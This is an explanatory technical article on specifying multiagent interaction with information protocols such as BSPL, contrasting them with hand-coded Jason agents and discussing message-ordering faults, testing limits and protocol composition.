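# Information Protocols for Multiagent Systems: Specifying the Interaction Before Programming the Agents

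## Agents, messages and protocols

An information protocol specifies the messages that independent programs may send one another. For each message, it specifies the sender, the receiver, the information the message carries, and what the sender must and must not already know. It does not specify how the programs work internally. Computer scientists developed the idea for multiagent systems, in which several programs act for different people or organisations and interact only through messages. *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming* (Singh, 2011) introduced the main language for writing such protocols, BSPL (the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language).

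Anyone who builds a multiagent system has to decide which messages agents may send and when. They can set these rules out in a protocol, a specification that people and software tools can check before anyone programs an agent, or they can leave them to the agents' code.

### Agents and roles

An agent is a program that decides and acts for someone, called its principal, who may be a shopper, a bank or a hospital. Multiagent systems differ from other networked software in that no agent controls another. Chopra and Singh (2011) illustrate this with online auctions in *Agent Communication*, a textbook chapter. If the auctioneer's program controlled the bidders' programs, it could make any of them bid any amount, and the result would no longer resemble an auction. In fact, the auctioneer's program can only send messages and see what comes back. Autonomy in this sense doesn't depend on how sophisticated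 an agent is, so a bidding program with a fixed list of maximum prices is as autonomous as one that reads its owner's mail to work out what the owner would like to buy.

Different companies also write their own agents, so the people who program a shop's agent usually cannot read the code of the agents that will buy from it. They only need to know which messages to expect and under what conditions. A protocol specifies this for roles rather than for particular programs. A role is a part, such as Buyer or Seller, that any suitable agent can play. A wholesaler's agent may play Seller to shops and Buyer to manufacturers.

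Take a small purchase between these two roles. Buyer sends a *Request* that names an item. Seller answers with an *Offer* that adds a price. Buyer sends either *Accept* or *Reject*. After an acceptance Seller sends *Deliver* and Buyer sends *Pay*. (Physical acts such as handing over a parcel count as messages here, which keeps the model simple.)

The list of messages leaves several questions open. Can Seller make an offer that nobody asked for? Can Buyer accept an offer after rejecting it? Must payment wait for delivery, or delivery for payment, or can each happen without waiting for the other? If Buyer has asked for both figs and jam, which one is an offer of €10 for?

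Any two programs that carry out purchases implement answers to all of these questions. A selling agent that ships only after the money has arrived implements an answer about order, even if its programmer never considered the question. The same is true of a buying agent that matches each offer to the most recent request. So the rules exist as soon as the programs run. If nobody has written them down in one place, they are scattered through the conditions, flags and timeouts of both programs, which probably have different owners.

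### What each agent can see

Agents normally communicate by asynchronous messaging, as people do by email. The sender hands a message to the network and carries on, and the receiver gets the message whenever the network delivers it. This suits agents with different principals, because none has to wait for another, but it removes guarantees that programmers may be used to. The network may lose messages or deliver them late. It may deliver two messages from the same sender in the wrong order, or let a message from one sender overtake an earlier one from another. In the tutorial *Hands-on Interaction-oriented Programming*, Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues (2025) point out that developers commonly rely on infrastructure that preserves the order of messages between one sender and one receiver, as TCP, the internet's standard connection service, does. They count this as a hidden assumption, because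 the agents then work correctly only over such a network.

Even on a perfect network, messages take time, and so the two sides of a purchase are usually looking at different records of it.

| What has just happened | Messages Buyer has sent or received | Messages Seller has sent or received |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer sends *Request* | *Request* | none |
| *Request* arrives, Seller sends *Offer* | *Request* | *Request*, *Offer* |
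| *Offer* arrives, Buyer sends *Accept* | *Request*, *Offer*, *Accept* | *Request*, *Offer* |
| *Accept* arrives | *Request*, *Offer*, *Accept* | *Request*, *Offer*, *Accept* |

Each right-hand column shows an agent's local state, which is all the messages it has sent or received so far. In the third row, Buyer has bought something, but Seller cannot tell whether Buyer has bought, is still thinking, or has lost interest. If Seller passes the parcel to a third role, Shipper, Buyer never sees the message between them. The state of the whole purchase is, in the tutorial's phrase, "stored nowhere".

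BSPL does without a central server, and Singh made this a principle of its design. A designer could route everything through a server that keeps the full record. That would work, but all the principals would also have to agree on the server.

Because agents have no shared record, each one can reliably follow only rules that it can check against its own local state. Seller cannot reliably obey "Seller may not deliver once Buyer has cancelled", because the cancellation may still be on its way. The rule can instead be written as "Seller may not deliver once it has received a cancellation". The parcel and the cancellation may still cross, and the designer has to decide what happens then.

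### Legal moves and decisions

Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025) write in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* that protocols define "the legal communicative moves". A move is the sending of one message. It is legal, in the sense used in chess, if the rules permit the role to send that message given its local state.

When Buyer has received an offer and has not yet answered it, it may legally send *Accept* or *Reject*. It may also do nothing, since permission to send a message does not oblige it to send one. Buyer chooses among these options based on matters that concern only its principal, such as the budget, the urgency, or a better price elsewhere. Likewise, Seller decides whether to ask €10 or €20 for the figs, but it may not legally make an offer in reply to a request it never received. Singh's definition of a protocol separates legal moves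 from decisions by leaving out the agents' internal reasoning.

The division also suggests how to split the programming work. *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) describes a programming model in which general-purpose software works out which messages an agent could validly send at a given moment, and the programmer writes only the code that chooses among them.

Designers must judge how much a protocol should constrain agents, and they can constrain them too much or too little. Chopra and Singh consider a protocol under which the merchant ships first and the customer pays afterwards. A customer who pays early breaks this protocol, even though the merchant loses nothing and the customer may have a good reason, such as getting the expense into this year's tax return. Whether to pay early should be the customer's decision, so the protocol is too strict. A protocol that lets Buyer send both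 *Accept* and *Reject* for the same offer is too loose, because Seller cannot tell whether there has been a sale. Chopra and Singh advise that protocols should constrain agents "no more than is necessary to ensure correctness", but the designer must still work out what correctness requires in each case.

The rules about legal moves do not determine what a message means once an agent has sent it, for instance whether an offer commits Seller to its price.

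### Earlier attempts at a common language

Researchers first tried to standardise the messages themselves. In the early 1990s a US-funded consortium, the ARPA Knowledge Sharing Effort, produced KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) describes a message as a wrapper around content in any language the agents like. The wrapper carries a label, the performative, which marks the content as a question, an assertion, a command and so on. For example, a query about the price of IBM shares goes to a stock server under the label *ask-one*, while *ask-all* would request every answer instead of one. The idea comes from the philosopher John Austin, who observed that speaking is often a way of acting, as when an umpire sends a player off by saying so. KQML treats each agent as a store of beliefs. An agent is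 supposed to send *tell* only for something in its own store, and the receiver then adds it to its own. This is reasonable if one team builds all the agents and they cooperate, but it is a poor model of agents with competing interests, such as a seller with stock to clear.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an industry and university standards body, followed with a stricter scheme. FIPA (2002) defines 22 message types, including *propose*, *accept-proposal* and *reject-proposal*. These types would cover most of the small purchase above. Each has a formal meaning in terms of beliefs and intentions. To send *accept-proposal*, the sender must believe that it intends the receiver to carry out the proposed action, and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on whether the sender has that intention.

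Munindar Singh, of North Carolina State University, had objected to definitions of this sort in 1998, while the standard was still a draft. Nobody outside an agent can inspect its beliefs, so nobody can tell whether it has used a message correctly, and a standard is of little use if nobody can test compliance with it. Chopra and Singh later gave the example of a merchant who tells a customer that a shipment will arrive on Wednesday, but it doesn't. The merchant may have been lying, sincerely mistaken, or unsure and keen to close the deal, and the customer can't find out which without auditing the merchant's databases. Chopra and Singh add that the belief-based meanings in the FIPA standard are "never used in multiagent systems", although they credit its other parts with real use.

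Those other parts include protocols, several of which FIPA published as diagrams in Agent UML, an adaptation of the charts that software engineers use to show messages passing between components. In the request protocol, an Initiator sends a request and a Participant either refuses, or agrees and then reports failure or success. The Participant may skip the agreement message unless the Initiator asked for it. Such a diagram sets out the legal moves and helps two programmers who have never met. But the notation has no exact mathematical meaning, as Chopra, Christie and Singh object, so no tool can verify that a diagram is free of dead ends or check a message against it. Other researchers responded with formal languages that describe the permitted order of messages. BSPL, introduced in 2011, has no explicit ordering and instead specifies the information each message needs and produces.

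### Rules that nobody wrote down

The question has drawn more interest since companies began building agents on large language models to shop, book and negotiate. Google leads one effort to standardise shopping, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). In *Strabo*, Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026) examined UCP's checkout procedure, which its designers specify through data formats, prose and sample exchanges. They found a rule that the specification leaves implicit: the shopper's agent must wait for the reply to one operation before starting the next on the same checkout. If the agent changes an order and confirms it without waiting, and the change is delayed, the merchant may process the confirmation first and place an order the shopper did not want. The code of any agent that uses UCP safely must therefore make it follow this rule.

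*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 current agent protocols, reached a related conclusion. Most of these protocols handle the transport and format of messages well but do much less to ensure that two agents understand a request in the same way. For example, a flight to Springfield could go to Illinois or Massachusetts. The shared specification does not settle such ambiguities, so developers end up handling them in their own prompts, wrappers and application code. The survey focuses more on what messages mean than on which messages are allowed, and it compares designs without counting failures.

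The conclusion drawn from this is contested. The 2025 toolsuite paper by Chopra and colleagues states it most plainly. It argues that when people build a multiagent system without specifying a protocol, the programmer implements the protocol anyway, in low-level agent code, and that for all but the most trivial protocols this is "bound to be complex and error-prone".

The small purchase shows why the first half of that claim is hard to dispute. The second half is a prediction about programmers, which the paper argues for but does not measure. Its argument is based on how many orders of events an agent must handle. A reduced version of the purchase has three messages, a request, a shipment and a payment. Buyer may pay at any time after asking, and Seller may ship as soon as it knows what Buyer wants. Each message is sent and received, which makes six events. The authors' software finds twelve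 different orders in which these events can occur, including some in which the payment arrives before the request. A hand-coded Seller has to behave properly in all of them, and in the worst case the number of orders grows exponentially with the size of the protocol.

This is a good reason to expect trouble, though twelve orders need not mean twelve pieces of code. A careful programmer can write an agent that looks only at what it has received and ignores the sequence, and the authors' own tools do more or less this automatically. The paper also does not specify when a protocol stops being trivial, and the authors have an interest in the answer because they build tools meant to solve the problem. Chopra and Singh concede in an earlier chapter that many protocols in practice specify only the flow of messages and not their meaning, and that these "seem to work fairly well" because the designers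 agree privately on how to interpret the messages and build that agreement into their agents. On their account, the agents then depend on one another's construction, which makes it difficult to replace one of them. A company that owns every agent in its system may find this acceptable, but a shop that has to deal with whatever agent a customer sends has no private agreement to rely on.

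## How hand-coded protocols go wrong

Programmers who hand-code a protocol usually write a handler for each type of message an agent can receive. The handler runs when the message arrives, checks how far the interaction has progressed, and typically sends a reply. This style, which researchers call reactive programming, leaves the rules of the interaction inside the agents, and it is common. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025), written outside the group that developed BSPL, found that most current multiagent frameworks have no clearly defined standard for how agents interact.

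### A merchant with two handlers

*Orpheus* (Baldoni, Christie and colleagues, 2025) uses a small merchant program to show where the style fails. The program plays Merchant in NetBill, an e-commerce protocol from the 1990s. Customer requests an item, Merchant quotes a price, and Customer accepts or rejects. If Customer accepts, Merchant sends the goods, Customer sends a payment order, and Merchant sends a receipt.

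The merchant program is written in Jason, a language for agents that have beliefs about the world, goals, and plans for reaching them. Researchers call this design BDI, for belief, desire and intention. The merchant's plans for *request* and *accept* are below, with some names shortened.

```
+request(Id, Item)[source(C)]
   : price(Item, P)
   <- +state(Id, quoting);
      .send(C, tell, quote(Id, Item, P)).

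+accept(Id, Item, P)[source(C)]
   : state(Id, quoting) & stock(Item, Goods)
   <- -state(Id, quoting);
      +state(Id, shipping);
      .send(C, tell, goods(Id, Item, P, Goods)).
```

Each plan starts with a trigger, the arrival of a message. The condition follows the colon, and the steps follow the arrow. Agents send every message with the KQML label *tell*, which adds the message's content to the receiver's beliefs. Christie, Singh and Chopra explain in *Argus* that the new belief then triggers a matching plan. If the plan's condition does not hold, the agent skips that plan and uses another if it has one.

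Suppose a customer sends a request, with identifier 1, for figs. Merchant looks up the price, records the state of sale 1 as "quoting", and sends a quote of €10. When the acceptance arrives, the plan checks the state, changes it to "shipping" and sends the figs. The programmer invented these states, and nothing outside the program defines what "quoting" means or which messages are legal in it.

Baldoni and colleagues attribute three faults to programs of this kind: incompatible message formats, illegal combinations of messages, and inflexibility about order. They argue from examples and do not measure how often programmers make these mistakes.

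### Formats that do not match

The format of each message exists only inside the plans that send and receive it. If another company's programmer puts the item before the identifier, the customer's agent sends `request(fig, 1)`. Merchant reads "fig" as the identifier and 1 as the item, finds no price for item 1, and skips the plan. The two agents' logs record that the request was sent and received, with no errors, but the customer waits forever. An extra field, such as a quantity, has the same effect, because the message no longer matches the trigger.

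A mix-up between two numbers is harder to notice. Suppose both agents support quantities, but one reads quantity and price in the opposite order. An order for two jars of jam at €10 each becomes an order for ten jars at €2. The total is €20 either way, so nobody notices until ten jars arrive.

This fault is a reason to define message formats in one shared place, which a plain data format can do without any rules about who may send what. Generated code doesn't fully remove the fault either. Baldoni and colleagues concede that in their own system a missing or extra field silently stops a plan from running, because the plan must match the message format exactly. They suggest tools that warn the programmer about such mismatches.

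### Combinations that should be illegal

A customer should accept a quote or reject it, but not both. Suppose a customer's agent has one plan that accepts any quote within budget and another that rejects a quote when a cheaper one arrives from a different shop. Each plan is sensible by itself. But if the cheaper quote arrives after the agent has accepted the first, the agent sends both *accept* and *reject* for the same sale.

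The outcome then depends on which message the network delivers first. If the acceptance arrives first, Merchant ships the figs, and its rejection handler, which only works in the "quoting" state, ignores the rejection. If the rejection arrives first, Merchant abandons the sale and then ignores the acceptance. The same two programs, given the same inputs, can therefore complete a sale in one run and not in the next.

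The programmer can prevent this by recording that the agent has answered the quote and checking the record in every plan that might answer it. But someone has to remember both steps in each new plan, and no tool can detect an omission, because the rule "one answer per quote" is not written anywhere a tool can read. Baldoni and colleagues trace the fault to this lack of a formal model. Their adapter, which is generated from a protocol, blocks the second answer.

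The merchant has a related weakness that they do not discuss. In the plan for *accept*, the price `P` comes from the customer's message, and the condition does not compare it with the quote. A customer who replies "I accept the figs at €1" gets them for €1. Adding the condition `price(Item, P)` prevents this, but it also turns away an honest customer if the merchant has changed its price since quoting, so the program has to store the quoted price for each sale. The listing is only an illustration, but it shows how the rules multiply when the programmer has to enforce them by hand.

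### Messages in an unexpected order

Baldoni and colleagues call the third fault inflexibility. Hand-coded state tracking makes agents move in lockstep, each expecting a particular message next. It handles concurrent activity, messages in unexpected orders, and more than two agents poorly.

This fault does not show up in the original NetBill. Every message after the request answers one from the other side, so within one sale neither agent ever has two messages on the way to it that could arrive out of order, unless a customer misbehaves as above. The fault appears when a protocol lets an agent act without waiting, as in the reduced purchase from the previous section, where Buyer may pay at any time after asking.

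Suppose Seller's handler for payments runs only in the state "shipping". If the payment arrives before the request, Seller has no state for this sale and skips the handler. The payment stays among Seller's beliefs, but Jason triggers a plan only when a belief arrives, so the handler won't run later. When the request comes, Seller ships the figs and waits for money it already has. The developer sees an unpaid order in one agent's records and a completed payment in the other's.

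A common fix is to have an agent leave a message in its inbox until the agent is ready to handle it. The workshop slides *Programming Multiagent Systems via Information Protocols* (Baldoni, Chopra and colleagues, 2024) warn that this can end in deadlock. For example, a seller whose code reads an acceptance before anything else will wait forever if the buyer has sent a rejection, even though the rejection is in its inbox.

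### Two senders, two handlers

The problem becomes unavoidable when an agent must combine messages from different senders. Baldoni and colleagues give the example of a warehouse with four roles. Merchant sends the items of an order one by one to Wrapper, and sends the shipping address to Labeler. Wrapper passes each wrapped item to Packer, and Labeler sends Packer one label for the whole order. Packer may report an item as packed once it has both that item and the label.

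Either can come first, so the programmer has to write two handlers. Without a check that the physical packing is finished, they look like this:

```
+labeled(Order, Label)
   : wrapped(Order, Item, Wrapping)
   <- .send(merchant, tell, packed(Order, Item, Wrapping, Label)).

+wrapped(Order, Item, Wrapping)
   : labeled(Order, Label)
   <- .send(merchant, tell, packed(Order, Item, Wrapping, Label)).
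```

The steps are identical, with the trigger and the condition swapped. Baldoni, Christie and colleagues noted in *Jason+BSPL* (2024), an earlier version of the work, that a network that keeps messages in order does not help. It orders only messages from the same sender, and here there are two senders. If the programmer writes only the handler for wrapped items, the system works as long as each label arrives first. When a label arrives after the wrapped item, Packer never reports the item, and Merchant sees an order stuck one step from completion.

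Even with both handlers, the published code can fail, though the paper does not mention this. Suppose an order contains figs and jam, and both arrive before the label. When the label triggers its handler, the handler's condition has two solutions, one for the figs and one for the jam. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) explains that BDI systems select one applicable plan instance in this situation and run it. Packer therefore reports one item and never reports the other. The three messages can arrive in six orders, and the fault appears in the two where the label comes last. To fix this, the programmer must make the label handler loop over every wrapped item.

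If a message depends on *k* others from different senders, the programmer needs *k* handlers, one for each message that could arrive last, and each handler must check that the other *k* − 1 have arrived. Four messages can arrive in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Each of the four handlers covers the six orders that end with its own message, so forgetting one breaks those six. A programmer who instead tracks progress with a state variable, as in the NetBill merchant, needs 16 states, one for each combination of messages that may have arrived.

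The code for the agent's own decisions also ends up in several places. If the warehouse holds back orders from customers who have not paid earlier bills, the programmer must add that check to every handler that can send *packed*. If one handler lacks it, the agent applies the policy only when messages arrive in certain sequences.

A good programmer would shorten this code by having every handler call one shared plan that checks whether everything has arrived and whether the agent has already sent the report. The check and the policy are then written only once, and each handler shrinks to a single line. But the programmer still has to work out which messages the report depends on and write a trigger for each, and gets no warning if they miss one.

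### Why tests miss these faults

When all the agents run on a developer's laptop, messages usually arrive in the same sequence every time. If Labeler has less work to do than Wrapper, the label arrives first in every test, and a Packer with only one handler passes. The label arrives late only after release, perhaps on a day when Labeler's server is slow, and a developer who reruns the order with the same data sees it succeed.

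Tests of a single agent can also miss mismatches between agents. The example in the documentation for Jason's *unit tests* checks that an agent called bob adds numbers correctly. The documentation of JaCaMo, a framework that includes Jason, describes such tests as covering behaviour that is disconnected from the other agents. To test the NetBill merchant this way, its programmer has to play the customer, and will naturally send messages in the format and order the merchant expects. The customer's programmer does the same when playing the merchant. Both test suites can pass even though the two agents cannot complete a sale together.

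Winikoff and Cranefield studied how much testing a goal-directed (BDI) agent needs by counting the different ways it can carry out one goal. All-paths coverage, a strict standard of testing, requires at least one test for each way. In their model, each goal has several plans, and each plan consists of actions and smaller goals. If a plan fails, the agent tries another plan for the same goal. The table gives their counts for two plans per goal and two smaller goals per plan.

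| Levels of goals | Successful runs if the agent never retries | Successful runs if it tries the other plan after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 | about 6.3 trillion |

Without retries, a run of the three-level program involves seven choices between two plans, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. Retries add runs in which one plan fails at some point and the other then succeeds, and these extra possibilities multiply at every level. The program contains only 62 actions. A procedural program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths. Winikoff and Cranefield also examined a business-process system at the carmaker Daimler with 57 goals. They estimated that it has between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ successful runs, depending on how many actions each plan contains, and concluded that testing a whole BDI system is not feasible.

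These numbers cover one goal in one agent, and the analysis deliberately leaves out parallel activity, so they do not include the different orders in which messages can arrive. Including those orders would make the numbers larger for a protocol, since two sequences of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. But the largest figures do not apply to a program like the NetBill merchant, because Jason retries a failed plan only if the programmer asks for it.

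All-paths coverage is also a very demanding standard. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) repeats the analysis for branch coverage, which requires only that the tests take every branch in the program at least once. The program with 6.3 trillion successful runs needs 141 tests to meet this standard. That is practical, but Winikoff stresses that branch coverage is a minimum and that an agent's behavior often depends on its history. Goal-directed programs still needed more tests than procedural programs of the same size in three of the four comparisons that allowed for a realistic amount of error handling.

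Neither standard would reliably expose the missing handler in Packer, because both count only paths through existing code. Suppose Packer has only a handler for wrapped items. One test sends the label and then the item, and Packer reports the item. Another sends the item without a label, and Packer correctly reports nothing. Together these tests take both branches of the handler, but they miss the fault, which appears only if the label arrives after the item. A tester who knows that the label can come late will test for this, but that knowledge is part of the protocol that nobody wrote down.

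Later work has mostly made tests easier to write and to judge. In *TDD for AOP*, Amaral, Hübner and Kampik built testing into the family of languages that includes Jason, and Jason's tests can now check whether an agent eventually reaches a goal while other agents are running. In *A Behaviour-Driven Approach for Testing Requirements via User and System Stories*, Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff (2023) derive tests from short descriptions of what users and the system need. Huang, Alexander and Clark observed that most testing techniques for multiagent systems lacked evidence that they work, so they used mutation testing, which plants faults in a Jason program and checks whether the tests detect them. Their tool works on individual agents, so it does not examine interactions between them.

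Agents built on language models may have an unlimited number of possible runs. *AgentAssay* (2026) treats a run as a sequence of actions and tool calls, and estimates the number of distinct sequences using a formula from ecology for the number of species in an area. If *d* is the number of distinct sequences in the tests, *f*₁ the number that appeared once and *f*₂ the number that appeared twice, the estimate is *d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂). With 40 distinct sequences, of which 20 appeared once and five twice, the estimate is 80, so the tests have covered about half. The measure does not record when messages arrived, so two runs with different arrival orders count as the same sequence if the agent takes the same actions in both.

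### When hand-coding is enough

Many systems never meet the conditions that cause most of these problems. Suppose a shop runs one reliable server, and a customer's agent waits for each reply before sending its next request. Each message then depends on exactly one earlier message, so *k* is 1, one handler is enough, and messages can arrive in only one order. The server keeps the authoritative record of the sale, so it can refuse if the customer's agent accepts and then tries to reject. A published data format prevents most mismatched messages. Ordinary web shops work roughly like this, and a developer who wrote a formal protocol for one would have to learn a new language and install an adapter to prevent faults that the design already rules out.

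The argument depends on the customer's agent waiting before it sends its next request, because a request sent too early can arrive before the previous one, as in the checkout example from the previous section. It also depends on having only two parties. If the shop hands deliveries to a courier whose agent reports directly to the customer, the courier's "delivered" can reach the customer's agent before the shop's "dispatched", and the customer's agent then needs a handler for each order of arrival.

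## Writing an information protocol

A BSPL protocol is a short text with no states, handlers or sequence of steps. The Purchase protocol below, the running example in the Kiko paper by Christie and colleagues, covers most of the small purchase from the first section. *RFQ* stands for "request for quotes", and text after a double slash is a comment.

```
Purchase {
  // who takes part
  roles Buyer, Seller
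  // what a finished purchase records
  parameters out ID key, out item, out price, out done

  // ask what something costs
  Buyer -> Seller: RFQ[out ID key, out item]
  // name a price
  Seller -> Buyer: Quote[in ID key, in item, out price]
  // accept that price
  Buyer -> Seller: Buy[in ID key, in item, in price, out done]
  // or turn it down
  Buyer -> Seller: Reject[in ID key, in price, out done]
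}
```

### What each line means

The `roles` line names the parts that agents will play. In BSPL, whoever sets up the system chooses the agents, and only one agent can play each role in an enactment (one run of the protocol). That rules out an auction with many bidders, so Chopra, Christie and Singh extended the language in *Splee* with roles that a set of agents can play.

The `parameters` line lists the information that a finished purchase produces. A parameter is a named piece of information, and its binding is the value it gets. An enactment is complete when every parameter on this line has a value. Singh took the idea from databases. Each purchase fills in one row of a table with columns for ID, item, price and done. The `done` column holds Buyer's answer, in whatever words Buyer chooses. The `key` mark means that the value of ID distinguishes one purchase from another.

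Each remaining line is a message schema, a template that gives the sender, the receiver, the message's name and its parameters. A message instance is one actual message with its values filled in, such as *RFQ*(1, bat). Every parameter in a schema has one of these marks:

- `in`: the sender must already know the value, and copies it into the message.
- `out`: the sender must not know a value yet, and creates one by sending the message.
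- `nil`: the sender must not know a value, and leaves the field empty.

An agent knows a value in this sense only if the value appears in a message that the agent has sent or received. A value that is only in its private database doesn't count.

To send *Quote*, Seller must know the ID and the item, which only *RFQ* creates, so Seller cannot make an offer that nobody asked for. Seller sets the price by sending the message. After that it knows the price, so it cannot send a second *Quote* for the same ID. In *Buy*, the price is marked `in`, so Buyer has to copy it from the quote. The customer in the previous section who accepted the figs at €1 would break this protocol, and software on Seller's side could detect that by comparing the two messages.

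### The sending rule and the integrity rule

Let L be an agent's local state, the set of messages it has sent or received. For a key value k, let known(L, k) be the set of parameters that have a value in at least one message in L with that key value. The agent may send a message m with key value k if both of these conditions hold:

- in(m) ⊆ known(L, k), and m repeats the known values;
- (out(m) ∪ nil(m)) ∩ known(L, k) = ∅.

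In words, the agent knows every parameter marked `in` and none marked `out` or `nil`. *Semantics and Verification of Information-Based Protocols* (Singh, 2012) gives the full definition. The rule also covers the key. *RFQ* marks ID as `out`, so Buyer must pick an ID that does not appear in any message it has sent or received.

Under the integrity rule, messages with the same key value must have the same value for every parameter they share. Suppose Buyer has sent *RFQ*(10, ball). As Christie and colleagues point out, *Quote*(10, hat, 10) would violate integrity, because purchase 10 would then have two items. *Quote*(11, hat, 10) would not, because it belongs to a different purchase, but under the sending rule Seller may send it only after receiving *RFQ*(11, hat).

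An agent can check the sending rule against its own records, but it can't check integrity for the whole system because no agent sees all the messages. In Purchase, the sending rule is enough because only Buyer creates values for ID, item and done, only Seller creates the price, and neither role can create the same value twice. A designer has to make sure that the rule is also enough in every new protocol.

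Neither rule restricts when an agent may receive a message, although its software can discard one that contradicts its records.

### Two purchases at once

The table follows one purchase, with ID 1, of a bat for €5. It lists only this purchase's messages, since Buyer may start another purchase at any time.

| Event | Buyer knows | Buyer may send | Seller knows | Seller may send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
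| Start | nothing | *RFQ* | nothing | nothing |
| Buyer sends *RFQ*(1, bat) | item = bat | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| *RFQ* arrives | item = bat | nothing | item = bat | *Quote* |
| Seller sends *Quote*(1, bat, 5) | item = bat | nothing | item = bat, price = 5 | nothing |
| *Quote* arrives | item = bat, price = 5 | *Buy* or *Reject* | item = bat, price = 5 | nothing |
| Buyer sends *Buy*(1, bat, 5, accepted) | item = bat, price = 5, done = accepted | nothing | item = bat, price = 5 | nothing |
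| *Buy* arrives | item = bat, price = 5, done = accepted | nothing | item = bat, price = 5, done = accepted | nothing |

When the quote arrives, *Buy* and *Reject* both become enabled messages, meaning Buyer could legally send either one and only the value of `done` is missing. Sending one gives `done` a value, which disables the other.

Suppose Buyer also sends *RFQ*(2, ball) and the network delivers this request before the one for the bat. Seller quotes €8 for the ball, then €5 for the bat. Buyer records the bat's price under ID 1 and the ball's under ID 2, so it can buy the bat and reject the ball. An ID also identifies which request the €10 offer in the first section answers. Without a key, the price could have only one value, and the two agents could trade only once.

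Buyer's program has to choose unique IDs. The Kiko examples generate them at random. Kiko also puts an identifier for the group of agents in every message, so that Buyer's purchases from different sellers stay separate.

Some interactions need more than one key. In Singh's insurance example, a policy number and a claim number together form the key, because a customer may make many claims under one policy and each needs its own response. Similarly, Purchase allows one price per ID, so a designer who wants Seller to make several offers adds a second key, such as an offer number. When two messages have different key parameters, Kiko compares the ones they share.

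### Why order and duplicates do not matter

The sending rule depends only on known(L, k), and L is a set, so the order in which messages were added to L and any duplicates make no difference. Values never change within an enactment, so a message that arrives late cannot be out of date. The order of the lines in the protocol does not matter either, because the sending rule does not depend on it. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) calls BSPL declarative for this reason, in contrast with order-based languages, which a later section compares with it.

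In the warehouse example, a single line of BSPL replaces Packer's two handlers:

```
Packer -> Merchant: Packed[in order key, in item key, in wrapping, in label, out packed]
```

A *Packed* message becomes available when Packer knows both the wrapping and the label, whichever came first. If the label arrives after both the figs and the jam, two *Packed* messages become available, one for each item. The hand-coded Packer reported only one of them.

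A message may arrive before the one that caused it. Christie and colleagues add a *Rescind* message that Seller sends to withdraw a quote, and they mark the parameter `rescinded` as `nil` in *Buy*. If *Rescind* reaches Buyer before the *Quote* it cancels, Buyer can't send *Buy*, even after the *Quote* arrives. Read literally, Kiko's formal check on incoming messages would discard that late *Quote*, because Buyer already knows a price for the ID. Discarding it is harmless here, since *Rescind* repeats the item and the price, but any other information in the quote would be lost. Singh's definition, by contrast, lets an agent receive any message at any time.

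Duplicates are harmless because they repeat values that the receiver already has. Chopra and colleagues note that a customer can send a request for a flower with ID 1 twice without violating the protocol, but cannot then send a request for a phone with ID 1. An agent can therefore resend a message that the network may have lost. Kiko runs over UDP, an internet service that may lose or reorder messages.

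These guarantees cover the agents' records, but not everything their code does. A program that charges a card each time a *Buy* arrives will still charge it twice if the message arrives twice.

### Expressing common requirements

Designers usually start from requirements such as "deliver only after the customer has accepted". To make one message depend on another, the designer gives the earlier message an `out` parameter that the later one has as `in`. Suppose Seller should deliver after *Buy*. It is tempting to give *Deliver* the parameter `in done`, but *Reject* also produces `done`, so Seller could then legally deliver goods that Buyer had turned down. *Deliver* needs something that only *Buy* produces, such as an address:

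```
Buyer -> Seller: Buy[in ID key, in item, in price, out address, out done]
Seller -> Buyer: Deliver[in ID key, in item, in address, out outcome]
```

*Buy* and *Reject* exclude each other because both have `out done`. This works reliably because Buyer is the sender of either message and knows at once which one it has sent.

A designer can allow concurrency without special notation. If the designer adds *Pay* with `in price`, `in address` and `out payment`, then Buyer can pay and Seller can deliver in either order or at the same time, because neither message uses information from the other. To require payment first, the designer adds `in payment` to *Deliver*. Singh compares this with restaurants, where customers pay first in a fast-food restaurant and last in a traditional one. A designer can express either convention with an extra parameter.

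Cancellation is harder because the cancellation and the parcel may cross in transit. The following lines adapt to the purchase an order protocol from Lichtenstein, Chopra and colleagues' *From Visual Choreographies to Flexible Information Protocols*.

```
Buyer -> Seller: Cancel[in ID key, in address, nil outcome, out rescind]
Seller -> Buyer: Deliver[in ID key, in item, in address, nil rescind, out outcome]
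Seller -> Buyer: ConfirmCancel[in ID key, in rescind, out outcome]
```

If *Cancel* arrives before Seller has delivered, Seller knows `rescind`, so it can no longer send *Deliver* and can only confirm the cancellation. If Seller has already delivered, it knows `outcome`, so it can't confirm the cancellation, and the sale goes ahead. Once Buyer has received the delivery, it also knows `outcome` and can no longer ask to cancel. In every case the purchase has one outcome, and Seller decides it. However, Buyer can only request a cancellation. In the Kiko example, *Rescind* is a unilateral withdrawal. If Buyer sends *Buy* while *Rescind* is on its way, the records show a purchase that is both withdrawn and accepted. This breaks neither rule, because no parameter has two values, but the two principals need some other agreement about what it means.

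Designers also use `nil` to let either side supply a value. Singh gives a version in which Buyer can send an *RFQ* with either `nil price` or `out price`. Seller has two matching versions of *Quote*, one that sets the price and one that repeats the price Buyer named.

### Combining protocols

A designer can build a protocol out of smaller ones. The `parameters` line then works as the smaller protocol's interface, and `in` on that line means the value must come from outside the smaller protocol.

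```
Payment {
  roles Payer, Payee
  parameters in ID key, in amount, out receipt

  Payer -> Payee: Pay[in ID key, in amount, out payment]
  Payee -> Payer: Confirm[in ID key, in payment, out receipt]
}

PaidPurchase {
  roles Buyer, Seller
  parameters out ID key, out item, out price, out done, out receipt

  Purchase(Buyer, Seller, out ID key, out item, out price, out done)
  Payment(Buyer, Seller, in ID key, in price, out receipt)
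}
```

Payment cannot run alone, because nothing in it produces an ID or an amount. In PaidPurchase, Purchase supplies both. Roles and parameters match by position, so Buyer becomes Payer and `price` becomes `amount`. The parameter `payment` is private to Payment, so other protocols can't refer to it.

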